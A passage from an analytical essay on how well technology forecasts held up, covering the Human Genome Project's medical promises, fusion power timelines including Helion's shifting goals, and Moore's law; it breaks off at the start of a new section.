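The verdict on cancer is the most debatable. Jesse Salk, an oncologist who also runs a sequencing company, told GEN that doctors routinely use genetic markers to choose drugs for lung, breast and bowel cancers. Joyner and Paneth cite a randomised trial in which patients whose treatment was based on tumour sequencing did no better than those given conventional treatment. Both can be true, because few tumours have a mutation that an existing drug can target.

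### Why Collins passed himself and his critics failed him

In *Has the revolution arrived?*, Collins (2010) reprinted a slide of six predictions he had made in 2000 for 2010. He predicted that predictive tests would exist for a dozen conditions, and that doctors would be able to reduce the risk for several of them. Many family doctors would begin to practise genetic medicine. Clinics would widely offer genetic testing of embryos, and people would argue about its limits. The United States would ban genetic discrimination, and access to genetic medicine would remain unequal. Collins judged that all six predictions had come true "with some caveats". HealthDay (2010), a medical news service, reported that most had come true.

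The list is fairly sound. Congress did pass a law against genetic discrimination in 2008, although it does not cover life insurance. The item about family doctors is the weakest. Laura Hercher, who directs research in human genetics at Sarah Lawrence College, told GEN in 2021 that doctors were still uncomfortable interpreting genetic results, and the national coalition set up to teach them had closed in 2013 for lack of funds.

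The six predictions concerned what clinics would offer, what the law would forbid and who would miss out, and none promised that anybody would get better. Joyner and Paneth instead assessed the 1999 lecture and the "complete transformation", asking whether genetics had improved the prevention and treatment of disease. They examined six ways of using genetics in medicine, including diagnosis, drug choice and gene therapy, and found that none had achieved what its advocates hoped. Collins's article and his critics' article therefore hardly contradict each other. Collins conceded in 2010 that the consequences for clinical medicine had been "modest" and that the project had not directly affected most people's care.

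However, Collins chose which of his own predictions to mark, which is a reason to be cautious about his good score. His slide leaves out the forecast about gene therapy for a few conditions, which GEN dates to the same period and which was also due in 2010. It also leaves out John's made-to-measure heart drugs.

Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate claims about components, capabilities and social effects. A component is a measurable part of a technology, such as the cost of sequencing a genome. A capability is something people can do with the technology, such as finding the gene behind a disease or repairing that gene in a patient. A social effect is a change across a population, such as longer lives. Collins's forecasts were most accurate about components and least accurate about social effects.

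### The cost of a genome

Since 2001, the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which Collins directed until 2008, has tracked sequencing costs at the centres it funds. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, gives the full series. Sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in September 2001 and $562 in May 2022, a roughly 170,000-fold drop.

NHGRI compares the fall in sequencing cost with Moore's law, which here means that computing power doubles every two years. At that pace, the cost would have fallen by a factor of about 1,300, to roughly $74,000. The actual fall was very uneven, as a breakdown of the same figures shows.

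| Period | Actual fall in cost | Fall at the pace of Moore's law |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | 13 times | 8 times |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | 920 times | 4 times |
| October 2011 to October 2015 | 6 times | 4 times |
| October 2015 to May 2022 | 2 times | 10 times |

Most of the fall in cost came in four years, after the centres replaced machines that read DNA through a limited number of fine tubes with machines that read millions of fragments at once. An analyst who applied Moore's law to the cost in late 2007 would have predicted that a genome would cost $1.8 million four years later, but it cost under $8,000. If the analyst had then assumed that the cost would keep falling at the rate of those four years, the prediction for 2015 would have been about $8, but a genome cost over $1,200. Since 2015 the cost has fallen more slowly than Moore's law would predict.

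The best forecast of the cost was the target of a grant programme. In February 2004 the National Institutes of Health, NHGRI's parent agency, offered grants to cut the cost ten-thousandfold in ten years, with an ultimate goal of $1,000. The Scientist's *NIH offers $1000 genome grant* put the cost at the time between $10 million and $50 million, so the ten-year target was $1,000 to $5,000. NHGRI's figure for January 2014 was $4,008. Engineers knew exactly what they had to reduce and could measure their progress every quarter. The sequencing company Illumina claimed a $1,000 genome also in 2014, though the cost at NHGRI's centres did not drop below $1,000 until November 2019.

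NHGRI based these estimates for a standard genome on the cost of reading a million letters of DNA from any organism, including chickens and sea urchins. They exclude quality control and most of the analysis, such as identifying the variants in a person's DNA and interpreting them. James Evans, a medical geneticist, told HealthDay in 2010 that interpreting genomes would make the Human Genome Project look like "small potatoes".

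Company figures are even harder to compare. In October 2026 Ultima Genomics (2026) announced equipment that it said would enable a $60 genome. Two months earlier, Human Longevity (2026) had begun selling clinical-grade sequencing to the public for $599. The first figure is a manufacturer's claim about the cost of sequencing and the second is a retail price, so the tenfold gap doesn't necessarily mean that either company is misleading anyone.

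### Why common diseases resisted

Cheap sequencing did transform research. Collins's laboratory and several others spent years searching for the gene that causes cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that clogs the lungs. They found it in 1989, at an estimated cost of $50 million. By 2010, Collins wrote, a good graduate student could do the same work in a few days.

Cystic fibrosis is a relatively easy case because faults in a single gene cause it. For diabetes or heart disease, many researchers hoped that a handful of common variants would explain most of the risk. They tested this with genome-wide association studies, which compare hundreds of thousands of points in the DNA of people with and without a disease and look for variants that are more frequent in the patients. An early study in 2005 found a variant with a large effect on macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in old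 age. But later studies linked most common diseases to hundreds of variants each, nearly all with small effects.

If one man in ten develops a disease and John carries a variant that raises the risk by a tenth, his risk is 11 per cent instead of 10. His appointment would give a sensible doctor no reason to treat him differently. Adding up the effects of hundreds of variants gives a better prediction, but this is useful only if it improves on what doctors already know from family history, weight and blood pressure. Joyner and Paneth found that it added little for coronary heart disease.

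They also concluded that association studies had contributed little to the pipeline of new drugs. That was a reasonable reading in 2019, but a variant's small effect does not show that its gene is a poor target, because a drug can alter the activity of the gene's product much more than the variant does. Statins, for example, lower cholesterol substantially by blocking an enzyme, while common variants in the gene for that enzyme change cholesterol only slightly.

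Most of the work of developing a drug comes after researchers have found a good target. A company must find a molecule that hits the target safely, test it in animals, and then run several rounds of trials in people, most of which fail. Suppose it takes three years to find the gene and twelve more to develop the drug. If sequencing became free and instantaneous, the total would drop only from fifteen years to twelve. Prevention can take longer. To prove that John's programme works, researchers would have to follow thousands of healthy young people until some had heart attacks.

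Population health is the hardest test of the genome project's promises, and Joyner and Paneth found that the project had no effect on life expectancy or any other public health measure. This is strong evidence against the forecast of a complete transformation, but weaker evidence against genetic medicine as a whole, because rare diseases barely affect average life expectancy. If a gene therapy gave seventy extra years to one baby in every 10,000, average life expectancy would rise by about two and a half days, which is too little to notice in population statistics.

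### Was it a revolution?

Some social scientists had doubted the timetable early on. In 2004 Paul Nightingale and Paul Martin compared research spending in medical biotechnology with a range of output measures and found that output had not kept pace, according to the abstract reposted in GMWatch's *The myth of the biotech revolution* (2004). They concluded that the field was following a familiar pattern of "slow and incremental technology diffusion", in which an innovation spreads as people work out how to use it. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, quoted their complaint of a "substantial mismatch" between reality and what policymakers and consultants expected.

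*The myth of the biotech revolution* (Hopkins, Martin and colleagues, 2007), a longer review that Nightingale co-wrote, found no evidence of a revolution in technological, clinical or organisational change. It warned that governments that assumed one would overestimate how fast things would change. This kind of evidence is limited because research spending in any year pays for drugs that may arrive fifteen years later, so outputs would lag during a boom even if the boom eventually paid off. The argument therefore needs testing against later results.

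The history of gene therapy supports the view that promised cures arrive slowly. Doctors began the first approved trial in 1990. US regulators approved Luxturna, for a rare inherited blindness, in 2017, and Zolgensma, for the muscle-wasting disease spinal muscular atrophy, in 2019. Approval has not guaranteed use. In 2025 Pfizer dropped a gene therapy for haemophilia less than a year after its American approval, citing weak interest from patients and doctors.

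A highly effective drug for cystic fibrosis arrived thirty years after the gene was identified. In January 2019, Joyner and Paneth wrote that the new drugs for the disease had modest effects and huge costs. That October, US regulators approved Trikafta, a combination of three drugs that greatly improves lung function and is suitable for about nine in ten patients. The wait was as long as Nightingale and Martin would have expected, but the benefit to patients was hardly incremental. Their phrase doesn't distinguish the pace of progress from the size of the eventual improvement.

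Gene editing moved faster. Researchers showed in 2012 that they could programme the CRISPR system, a bacterial defence against viruses, to cut DNA at a chosen place. Eleven years later British and American regulators approved Casgevy, a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia reported treating a baby with an editing drug that their team had designed in about six months for the child's own mutation. Association studies published in 2007 and 2008 led researchers to the gene that Casgevy switches off, which counts against the harshest view of such studies. But Casgevy costs $2.2 million in the United States, and patients need chemotherapy first, so relatively few have received it.

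Cancer drugs show the same mixture. Researchers identified changes in the ALK gene in some lung cancers in 2007, and US regulators approved crizotinib, which targets them, in 2011. Collins's *A genome story* describes a patient, Beverly Sotir, who took the drug and saw some of her tumours vanish within six months. But the drug works in only about 5 per cent of lung cancer patients. A drug against KRAS, a much more common cancer gene known since the early 1980s, did not reach patients until 2021.

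Nightingale, Martin and Hopkins were right about medicine as a whole, and a policymaker who believed them in 2004 would have planned better than one who expected the transformation predicted for 2020. But their view would have been a poor guide to any particular disease. Genomics changed the treatment of some single-gene disorders and small groups of cancers very quickly once a method worked, while it changed little for the common diseases of middle age.

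### Where the money went and where the promise moved

Drug companies invested in genomics before they knew whether the promised cures would arrive. Derek Lowe, a chemist who had worked for Bayer, recalled that the company "committed half a billion dollars" to human genome research and got nothing for it. This is his recollection rather than an audited account, and Bayer may not have spent everything it committed. Still, there is broader evidence that companies responded to the excitement.

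Hermosilla and Lemus (2016), in *Scientific Support for Genetically-Targeted Therapies*, compared drug projects with the genetic association studies published for each disease. Between 2006 and 2010, companies started more projects for diseases that new studies had linked to genes than for other diseases. After 2010, new studies no longer had this effect. The two economists think firms invested too early because each feared that a rival would get there first. Their explanation resembles van Lente's account of why companies joined the membrane field.

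They call their explanation a "hype" hypothesis, but the same pattern could appear if firms tried a promising method, saw poor results and sensibly stopped. A drug project that began in 2006 would rarely have reached large trials by 2010, so failures among those projects can explain only part of the change.

The vision survived its disappointments because the predicted dates moved later. In 2000 Collins expected the transformation between 2015 and 2020. In 2010 he told HealthDay that most of the revolution lay "ahead in the next 10 to 20 years", or between 2020 and 2030. If both statements describe the same event, the midpoint of his forecast moved seven and a half years later over that decade. In *A genome story* he hoped for the benefits over one or two decades "or however long it takes", which sets no deadline and so can't be scored as a forecast.

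Collins also cited what he called the First Law of Technology, that people overestimate the short-term effects of a discovery and underestimate the long-term ones. The law fits sequencing badly, since even over fifteen years he underestimated how far the cost would fall. It may turn out to fit medicine. But someone who accepts the law in advance can treat every missed date as a sign that the benefits are still coming, as a believer in the hype cycle can.

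The term "personalised medicine" also gave way to "precision medicine", for which President Obama requested $215 million in 2015. Joyner and Paneth noted that some advocates had started to include information from beyond the genome. This may be good science, because genes alone predict little about common diseases, but it also means that a future success could owe little to the genome sequence behind the original promise.

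The promise of genomic cures now centres on data analysis. PacBio, which makes sequencing machines, has announced a partnership with Verily Health to produce genomic data for "biomedical AI". Governments are also still buying sequencing. In November 2026, Ultima Genomics announced a major sequencing award from the third phase of Singapore's national precision medicine programme. Singapore can count the genomes as they arrive, but it will take decades to learn whether Singaporeans live longer because of them, and even then the effect of sequencing will be hard to separate from everything else that has changed.

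## Fusion power: public plans and company deadlines

In fusion the machine itself is late, whereas scientists finished sequencing the human genome early and only the cures came late. In 1976 American officials published a plan that could have put fusion electricity on the grid by 2000. Fifty years later no fusion plant has supplied any, partly because the government never paid for the plan. Fusion is therefore a good test case for when a missed date should count against the people who set it.

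### How much energy is enough

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, releasing the energy that makes the sun shine. Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide at high speed. To reach those speeds, researchers heat the fuel, usually deuterium and tritium (two heavy forms of hydrogen), to more than 100 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have separated into nuclei and electrons. Even then, two approaching nuclei are about a thousand times more likely to bounce apart than to fuse, according to Dean's *Fifty years of U.S. fusion research*, so a machine has to hold the plasma together long enough for the nuclei to collide many times.

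Most machines do this in one of two ways. A tokamak, which Soviet physicists made widely known in the late 1960s, holds the plasma in a doughnut-shaped chamber with strong magnets. In inertial fusion, powerful lasers hit a small pellet of fuel. The pellet's surface flies off and drives the rest inwards, and the fuel burns before it can fly apart.

Physicists measure progress by the scientific gain, written Q, which is the fusion energy released divided by the energy that went into heating the fuel. When Q is above 1, the fuel has released more energy than it received. A power station has to generate more electricity than the whole plant uses, which is much harder.

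The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser system in California, shows how far apart these tests are. In December 2022 its lasers delivered about 2 megajoules to a pellet that released 3.15 megajoules, so Q was about 1.5. But the lasers had used about 422 megajoules of electricity, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). If a power station could turn 40 per cent of the fusion energy into electricity, it would get back about 1.3 megajoules, or 0.3 per cent of what the lasers used. The pellet would have had to release about 335 times as much energy to replace all the electricity used. The comparison is harsh because the facility's builders wanted it for weapons research and did not try to make the lasers efficient.

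A power plant must also keep running. Alain Bécoulet, chief scientist of the international fusion project ITER, expects experiments to produce substantial fusion power within a decade, but perhaps in bursts of no more than 20 seconds. The reactor chamber must survive intense heat and radiation for years. Tritium fuel is rare, so most plants would have to make their own, which TechSpot reports researchers have done only in the laboratory.

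### The plant that was due in 2000

*Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) summarises the 1976 plan from the US Energy Research and Development Administration. The plan's central claim was a conditional forecast: if the government built a sequence of advanced test machines in good time, a demonstration power plant could supply the grid by 2000. The planners described several levels of effort and gave earlier dates for those with more funding. They warned that at the lowest level the country might never have a practical fusion plant.

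Congress wrote the plan into the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which President Carter signed on 7 October 1980. The Act called for a "$20 billion, 20-year" effort, or $1 billion a year on average. Three months later President Reagan took office and declared the energy crisis over, and the government never carried out the Act. In fiscal year 1990 the fusion budget was $318 million, less than a third of the planned average even before allowing for inflation.

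That year, a panel under Guyford Stever, a former presidential science adviser, recommended a new target of 2025 for the demonstration plant. Its members assumed the government would build a machine called the Compact Ignition Tokamak in the early 1990s and raise the budget to $620 million by 1996. The government never built the machine, and the 1996 budget was $244 million, 39 per cent of the assumed amount. Congress then told the Department of Energy to stop working to a schedule and concentrate on the underlying science. It also ordered the department to close its largest tokamak and withdraw from ITER, and the United States withdrew in 1998.

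After this, American planners mostly stopped giving dates. The department's advisers described a restructured programme without a target year for a power plant, and the long-range roadmap that followed had no timetable. In 1999 Michael Holland, who examined the fusion budget for the White House, said that his office saw fusion "as a science program and not an energy technology program" and would judge it on scientific excellence. In van Lente's account, an accepted promise becomes a requirement. Here officials dropped the requirement and kept funding the programme on a smaller budget, with no deadline for producing electricity.

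Meanwhile, the fusion power produced in laboratory experiments grew about 100-million-fold in 20 years, to more than 10 megawatts in the mid-1990s. But the machines could hold that power for only a few seconds, and nobody was building the ones that might hold it for longer. Anyone who plotted only the power produced would have wrongly thought a power station was very close.

### Can a forecast fail if nobody pays for it?

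Dean blames politicians. He ran magnetic fusion research at the Department of Energy in the 1970s and later led Fusion Power Associates, a non-profit foundation, so he is defending a programme he helped run. In his view, by 2002 fusion had been ready for engineering development for more than 20 years, but "a weak-willed government" would not fund it.

The defence is logically sound, because a promise to build a plant by 2000 if the money is provided isn't broken when the money isn't provided. But the forecast did not succeed either, so it gives no evidence that the planners understood how long the work would take. The warning that low funding might mean no plant at all did fit what happened. But a sceptic who thought fusion power was impossible would also have predicted no plant, so the outcome cannot show who was right.

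The condition was also too vague. Suppose the government had paid for every machine, and one had run five years late because its magnets failed. A defender could still have said that the machines were not built "in a timely fashion". The budget in the 1980 Act would have been a better condition, because anyone can check whether Congress spent $20 billion.

A conditional forecast also leaves out something that an outsider needs to know, which is how likely the condition is. The full calculation is:

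P(plant by 2000) = P(plant | money) × P(money) + P(plant | no money) × P(no money)

The planners gave no probabilities, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose they thought a plant by 2000 had a 60 per cent chance with full funding and no chance without it, and that there was a 20 per cent chance of getting the funding. The overall chance would be 12 per cent. An engineer could honestly say "60 per cent" while an electricity company sensibly planned for no plant. People get confused when someone repeats the date without saying that it depended on full funding.

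The only full test would have been to fund the programme and wait, but a partial test was possible because the government built the first machine in the sequence, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton. Its designers aimed for a Q of about 1, and its best result, in 1994, was about 0.27. The Joint European Torus in England reached 0.67 in 1997. The large Japanese tokamak never used tritium, so the claim that it reached break-even rests on a calculation of how it would have performed with tritium. Dean's statement that all three machines achieved conditions "approximating" break-even is generous.

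These shortfalls suggest that the demonstration plant would have been late even with full funding, although they don't show how late. Dean thinks the Compact Ignition Tokamak would probably have achieved ignition, the point at which fusion heats the fuel enough to sustain itself, by 2004. He may be right, but nobody built the machine, so his estimate can't be tested.

### Projects that did get the money

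NIF is a better guide to what happens when a government does pay, because the US nuclear weapons programme funded it. In 2002, when the laser was under construction at a cost of $2.2 billion, Dean wrote that it was meant to ignite a pellet "some time after 2010". In 2004 he wrote "around 2010". The first prediction came true, but it could hardly have failed because it set no latest date. The second gave an approximate date and was wrong by about 12 years, since ignition took 18 years from 2004 instead of the six Dean expected.

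This delay was due more to physics than to money. The builders finished the laser in 2009, but the laboratory's campaign to reach ignition by 2012 failed. The pellets did not collapse as evenly as computer models had predicted, and researchers spent the next ten years finding out why. NIF is only loosely comparable to the 1976 plan, because it is a single laser machine and the planners wanted a series of tokamaks. But its delay shows that a fully funded fusion project can miss its date by more than a decade because of the physics.

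ITER has been slower still. Its design began after a summit between Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985, and its partners are now assembling it in southern France. They want it to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a Q of 10, but it will not generate electricity. A 2016 timetable scheduled its first plasma for 2025 and the start of full experiments with deuterium and tritium for 2035. In July 2024 its managers announced that research would begin in 2034 and the deuterium-tritium experiments in 2039. They blamed the delay on the pandemic and faults in major components, among other things.

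### Measuring slippage

One can compare delays like these by calculating slippage, the number of years a predicted date moves back per calendar year. If the date never moves, slippage is 0. If fusion is always 30 years away, as an old joke says, slippage is 1, because the date moves back as fast as time passes. ITER's deuterium-tritium date moved back four years in eight, so its slippage was 0.5. Between 1976 and 1990, the official American target for a demonstration plant moved from 2000 to 2025, which is 25 years in 14, or a slippage of 1.8.

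Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tried to measure this for the whole field. They collected 45 sources from the mid-1980s to 2022 and recorded how many years away each one put fusion. They then fitted a straight line and a curve to the estimates for demonstration plants, and did the same for commercial plants. The expected wait on their curve for demonstration plants rose from 19.3 years to 28.3 over one decade, barely changed over the next (27.8), and then fell to 17.8 by the time they wrote.

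Adding each wait to the year it applied to gives a predicted date. The table counts back from 2023, when the paper appeared.

| Year | Years away | Predicted date | Slippage over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 | 2012 | |
| 2003 | 28.3 | 2031 | 1.9 |
| 2013 | 27.8 | 2041 | 0.95 |
| 2023 | 17.8 | 2041 | 0 |

The data end in 2022. Counting from that year would make every date one year earlier but would not change the slippage. Only one of the four dates, 2012, has passed, and it was wrong.

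Takeda and colleagues say the joke that fusion is always 30 years away is now "proven wrong, technically speaking". They are right that the wait has not stayed at 30 years. But over the whole period the predicted date slipped by 28.5 years in 30, or 0.95 years per year, which is almost exactly the one year per year that the joke implies. All of the improvement came in the last ten years, when the predicted date stopped moving.

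The wait for a plant depends heavily on whether that continues. If slippage is s, each passing year brings the plant only 1 − s years closer, so a plant that seems R years away will take R ÷ (1 − s) years. With R at 17.8 and no slippage, it arrives in 2041. The straight line for demonstration plants implies a slippage of about 0.75, which would mean waiting 71 years, until 2094. At 0.95 the wait would be 356 years. These numbers aren't a sound basis for planning, but they show that an estimate of 17.8 years is of little use without some idea of future slippage.

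The data are also poor. About a dozen of the 45 entries are versions of the joke. One source mentions "the old joke" that fusion has always been 50 years away, and the table lists this as a 50-year forecast. It lists Francis Chen's book the same way, although he wrote it partly to dispel the idea that fusion is always 50 years away. Takeda and colleagues assumed that people who quote such a number share the feeling behind it, which is untrue of Chen. Most of the jokes are in the commercial group, so they distort the four values above less.

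The table also misreports two sources in the demonstration group. It lists Dean's history as a 2005 forecast of a plant in 20 years, but Dean was reporting the target that the Stever panel had set in 1990 and explaining that the money for it never came. Another source says that most companies expect no fusion power on any grid until the 2030s "at the earliest". The table records this lower limit as an estimate of eight years.

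The straight lines, which suggest steady progress, are not statistically significant. If there were no trend, chance would produce lines this steep about one time in five for demonstration plants and one in six for commercial ones. According to the table of results, the wait shortened by 0.25 years per year for demonstration plants and 0.43 for commercial plants. One sentence in the text swaps these two figures, but the next gives them correctly.

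The curves fit better and are statistically significant, but their predictions are strange. The curve for demonstration plants peaks at 29.2 years in 2006 and then falls increasingly steeply. Its value in 2022 is 17.8 years, which implies a plant in 2040, but if the curve is extended past the data, it reaches zero in about 2031. The safest reading of the paper is that people writing about fusion became more pessimistic around 2000 and more hopeful after 2010. Some of the new hope came from private companies, which had begun to promise plants by much earlier dates than governments did.

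### Helion's changing goals

Fusion companies raised $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Helion Energy, founded in 2013, has set the boldest deadlines among them. In November 2021 Helion (2021) announced that it had raised $500 million to complete Polaris, its seventh prototype, with another $1.7 billion available if it reached certain milestones. It expected Polaris to be the first fusion machine to demonstrate net electricity (producing more than it uses), and planned to do this in 2024.

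Eighteen months later, Helion agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from its first power plant, now called Orion (Helion, 2023). The company promised to deliver at least 50 megawatts or pay a financial penalty, Gordon (2023) reported in Fortune. A penalty gives a company a reason to be careful about dates, but outsiders can't tell how strong that reason is without knowing the amount.

The wording of both goals has changed since then.

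| Date | Goal for Polaris | Goal for Orion |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Demonstrate net electricity in 2024 | None yet |
| May 2023 | Demonstrate the ability to produce electricity in 2024 | Begin producing electricity by 2028, and 50 megawatts after a one-year ramp-up |
| July 2025 | | Deliver electricity to Microsoft by 2028 |
| February 2026 | | "First electrons to the grid in 2028" |
| September 2026 | Demonstrate electricity from fusion, with no date | "Begin initial operations in 2028" |

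In *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, Neuhauser (2026) reported for Axios that the company had removed from its website a prediction that its Orion plant would begin producing electricity by 2028. Helion did not define "initial operations". Its public affairs director, Jackie Siebens, told a conference that the plant would "in no universe" reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028. An executive said that full power would not come before 2029 or 2030.

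The 2023 announcement allowed a year of ramp-up after the plant came online, which already implied 50 megawatts in 2029, so the delay to full power is smaller than it sounds. The change from "producing electricity" to "initial operations" matters more. Siebens said the contract requires Orion to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028. A plant can connect to the grid to draw power from it, so Helion might be able to meet that wording without supplying any. As recently as February, its chief executive, David Kirtley, had told Fortune (2026) that the company was on schedule to send electricity to the grid in 2028, though he called the target aggressive.

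Helion changed the Polaris goal before the 2024 deadline had passed, earlier than the Axios story suggests. The word "net" was already missing from the May 2023 announcement, and Helion slides from the same year give the goal as "Demonstrate electricity from fusion". Helion's *Converting fusion energy into electricity* explains that "net" did not fit the prototype's commercial aims and was less clear than the company had intended.

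But "net electricity" is the clearer of the two phrases. Suppose Polaris takes 50 megajoules from the capacitors that store its electricity and returns 45, of which 0.1 came from fusion. Helion could truthfully say that it had produced electricity from fusion, but the machine would have lost 5 megajoules. Meeting the new goal would still be a real experimental result and a first, but it would not show that Polaris had met the old one. In 2026, the company still described even the new goal as something Polaris would do in the future.

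Investors have kept funding the company despite this. In June 2026 it raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion (Proctor, 2026, *Helion Announces $465-Million Funding Round to Support Fusion Energy*). A week after the Axios story it added $35 million (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*). Investors could accept a high valuation without believing the company's dates. If a working fusion company would be worth $300 billion, a 5 per cent chance of success is worth $15 billion, and investors could pay that while thinking they would probably lose the money.

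Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was Helion's executive chairman when he led its 2021 funding round, and he had invested $375 million in the company by 2023. He also makes well-known forecasts about AI, but Helion's missed date is not evidence that they are wrong, because they concern a different technology built by different engineers.

### Whether Helion's machine can work

In Helion's unusual design, the machine forms two rings of plasma, drives them together and squeezes the result with magnets. The hot plasma then expands and pushes back against the magnetic field, which drives an electric current straight into capacitors, without a steam turbine. The company's long-term fuel is deuterium and helium-3. Helium-3, a light form of helium, is very rare on Earth, so Helion plans to make its own.

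Helion's *How to make fusion electricity without ignition* argues that the company can succeed even with a Q below 1, because its machine recovers most of the energy put in. If a pulse uses 100 units of electricity and the machine recovers 95, fusion has to supply just over 5 units of electricity for a net gain. If the machine recovers only 85, fusion has to supply just over 15. The design therefore depends on very efficient recovery. *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, a physics text from September 2026, accepts that efficient conversion in both directions "could possibly solve the fusion problem" if the machine reaches fusion conditions, but it warns of steep technical challenges.

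Any machine that heats plasma by squeezing it must squeeze faster than the heat leaks out. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025) describes the best experiment by another company, General Fusion. The plasma became about 190 times denser, but the compression took 139 millionths of a second and the plasma could hold its heat for only about 84 millionths.

In two papers from 2026, physicists question whether Helion can do much better. Timothée Nicolas, a French plasma physicist, calculated that a machine like Polaris probably would not produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses. He told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seemed "wrong by orders of magnitude", though he described himself as fairly pessimistic about all fusion companies. Karl Lackner, a German plasma physicist, disputed the assumption that the fuel nuclei can stay much hotter than the electrons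 around them. Electrons do not fuse, so heat that leaks into them is largely wasted. Lackner thought the temperature difference would probably not last in a power plant.

According to *The Challenge for Adiabatically Heated FRC Based D-He Fusion* (2026), a reactor of this type would have to confine its plasma for more than 10 thousandths of a second, unless its magnetic field exceeded 25 tesla. In 2018 Helion told independent reviewers that an earlier machine had held its energy for 40 millionths of a second at 8 tesla, according to *Retrospective of the ARPA-E ALPHA fusion program* (2019). The required time is more than 250 times as long. Polaris, a newer machine, has a field of at least 15 tesla and may have narrowed this gap a great deal, but a working reactor would have to close it.

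Helion replies that it can recover electricity far more efficiently than historical estimates suggest, and can produce fusion and collect the energy before the fuel nuclei cool. It has some outside support from Alan Hoffman, who led earlier research on this kind of plasma at the University of Washington. He reviewed results from Polaris in February 2026 and said that he still saw "the technology scaling". But Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* reports that one of the company's co-founders has questions about its promises.

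Helion could answer most of the critics' objections by publishing measurements, for a series of pulses, of how much energy went in, how much came back and how much of that came from fusion. It has published some theory, including *Fundamental Scaling of Adiabatic Compression of Field Reversed Configuration Thermonuclear Fusion Plasmas* (Kirtley and Milroy, 2023), but Neuhauser found that it generally shares much less about its research than its competitors do. Until it releases those measurements, the calculations by Nicolas and Lackner are a good reason to doubt the 2028 date, though they don't prove that the machine will fail.

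### Commonwealth Fusion Systems

The obvious comparison is Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology spinout that is building a tokamak called SPARC near Boston. In 2020 its scientists and their university partners published papers in the *Journal of Plasma Physics* that described the design and predicted a Q of about 11, so outsiders could examine the assumptions years before the machine was ready.

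Its main new component is a stronger magnet. Brandon Sorbom, the company's chief science officer, says that experts who reviewed the early plans accepted the plasma physics and worried only about whether anyone could build the magnets. The first large prototype worked in 2021 and helped the company raise $1.8 billion. *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's engineers had tested 13 of the production magnets and found them almost identical. Shankland works for the company and the article is promotional, but working magnets are a kind of evidence that Drexler never had for his assemblers.

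Despite its openness, the company has fallen behind schedule. In 2021 it expected SPARC to demonstrate net energy in 2025. By 2025 the target was 2027, so it had slipped by about half a year for each year that passed, the same rate as for ITER's deuterium-tritium experiments. In August 2026 SPARC had not started, and the company expected to switch it on "in coming months".

Unlike Helion, Commonwealth has kept the same goal as its date moved. It still says that SPARC will reach a Q above 1, so everyone will be able to tell whether it has. This goal is easier than the one Helion set itself in 2021, because Q leaves out the electricity that runs the rest of the plant and SPARC will not generate electricity. The company plans to do that with a later machine, ARC, to be built in Virginia in the early 2030s.

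Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is confident that a pilot plant somewhere could produce more electricity than it uses by the late 2030s. He expects early plants to need about ten years of testing and thinks a commercial reactor is more likely around the middle of the century. *Nuclear energy*, a 2026 paper by Tang, Noll and colleagues in *Nature Energy*, argues that the main current fusion designs are unlikely to become competitive because their costs will fall too slowly as companies build more of them. This argument is about cost, so it would not change if SPARC reached a Q of 10 next year.

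## Computer chips and solar power: forecasts that were met or beaten

The costs of computer chips and solar panels fell quickly for decades as factories made more of them. Tang and colleagues doubt that the cost of fusion plants will fall in the same way. Chip forecasts were roughly right for a very long time, and most solar forecasts greatly underestimated progress. People therefore don't always expect too much of technology, though the cases of pig organs, assemblers and fusion plants might suggest that they do.

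### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore ran the research laboratory of Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian company that made chips, which are pieces of silicon that hold many transistors and other components. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) is mainly about cost. A piece of silicon and its package cost about the same regardless of how many components they hold, so adding components lowers the cost of each one. But a more complex chip is also more likely to have a flaw that ruins it, and beyond a certain point the waste outweighs the saving. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had roughly doubled every year, and Moore saw no reason for this to change for at least ten years.

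Ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024, so 50 components would become 51,200. Moore wrote 65,000, which is about what ten doublings give if you start from 64, the power of two nearest to 50.

By 1975 Moore had co-founded Intel, and his forecast had turned out well. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) divided the growth since 1959 into three factors. Chips had become 20 times larger, finer lines had packed components 32 times more densely, and cleverer design had added a factor of about 100, for a total of about 64,000. Moore expected chips to keep growing and lines to keep shrinking, but thought clever design could add at most another factor of four. He therefore predicted that by the end of the decade doubling would take two years instead of one.

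Moore was right about the new pace, but the slowdown came almost at once, earlier than he expected. Mollick's (2006) history of Moore's law explains that Moore was counting on a new kind of memory chip, which failed because natural background radiation disturbed it. Chips in the late 1970s had fewer components than he had forecast.

Without the revision, which changed the doubling time from one year to two, the forecast would have been far too high. Starting from 65,000 components in 1975, doubling every year would have put about 290 quadrillion on a chip by 2017, while doubling every two years gives 136 billion. The largest chips in 2017 had 30 billion transistors. The Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor* (2017) counts this as complying with the 1975 prediction. They were in fact a little over four years behind it, which is still remarkable after 42 years. Growth has slowed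 since. Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion transistors, but they are on two pieces of silicon, so each doubling of the number on a single piece since 2017 has taken nearly four years.

### A target that rivals shared

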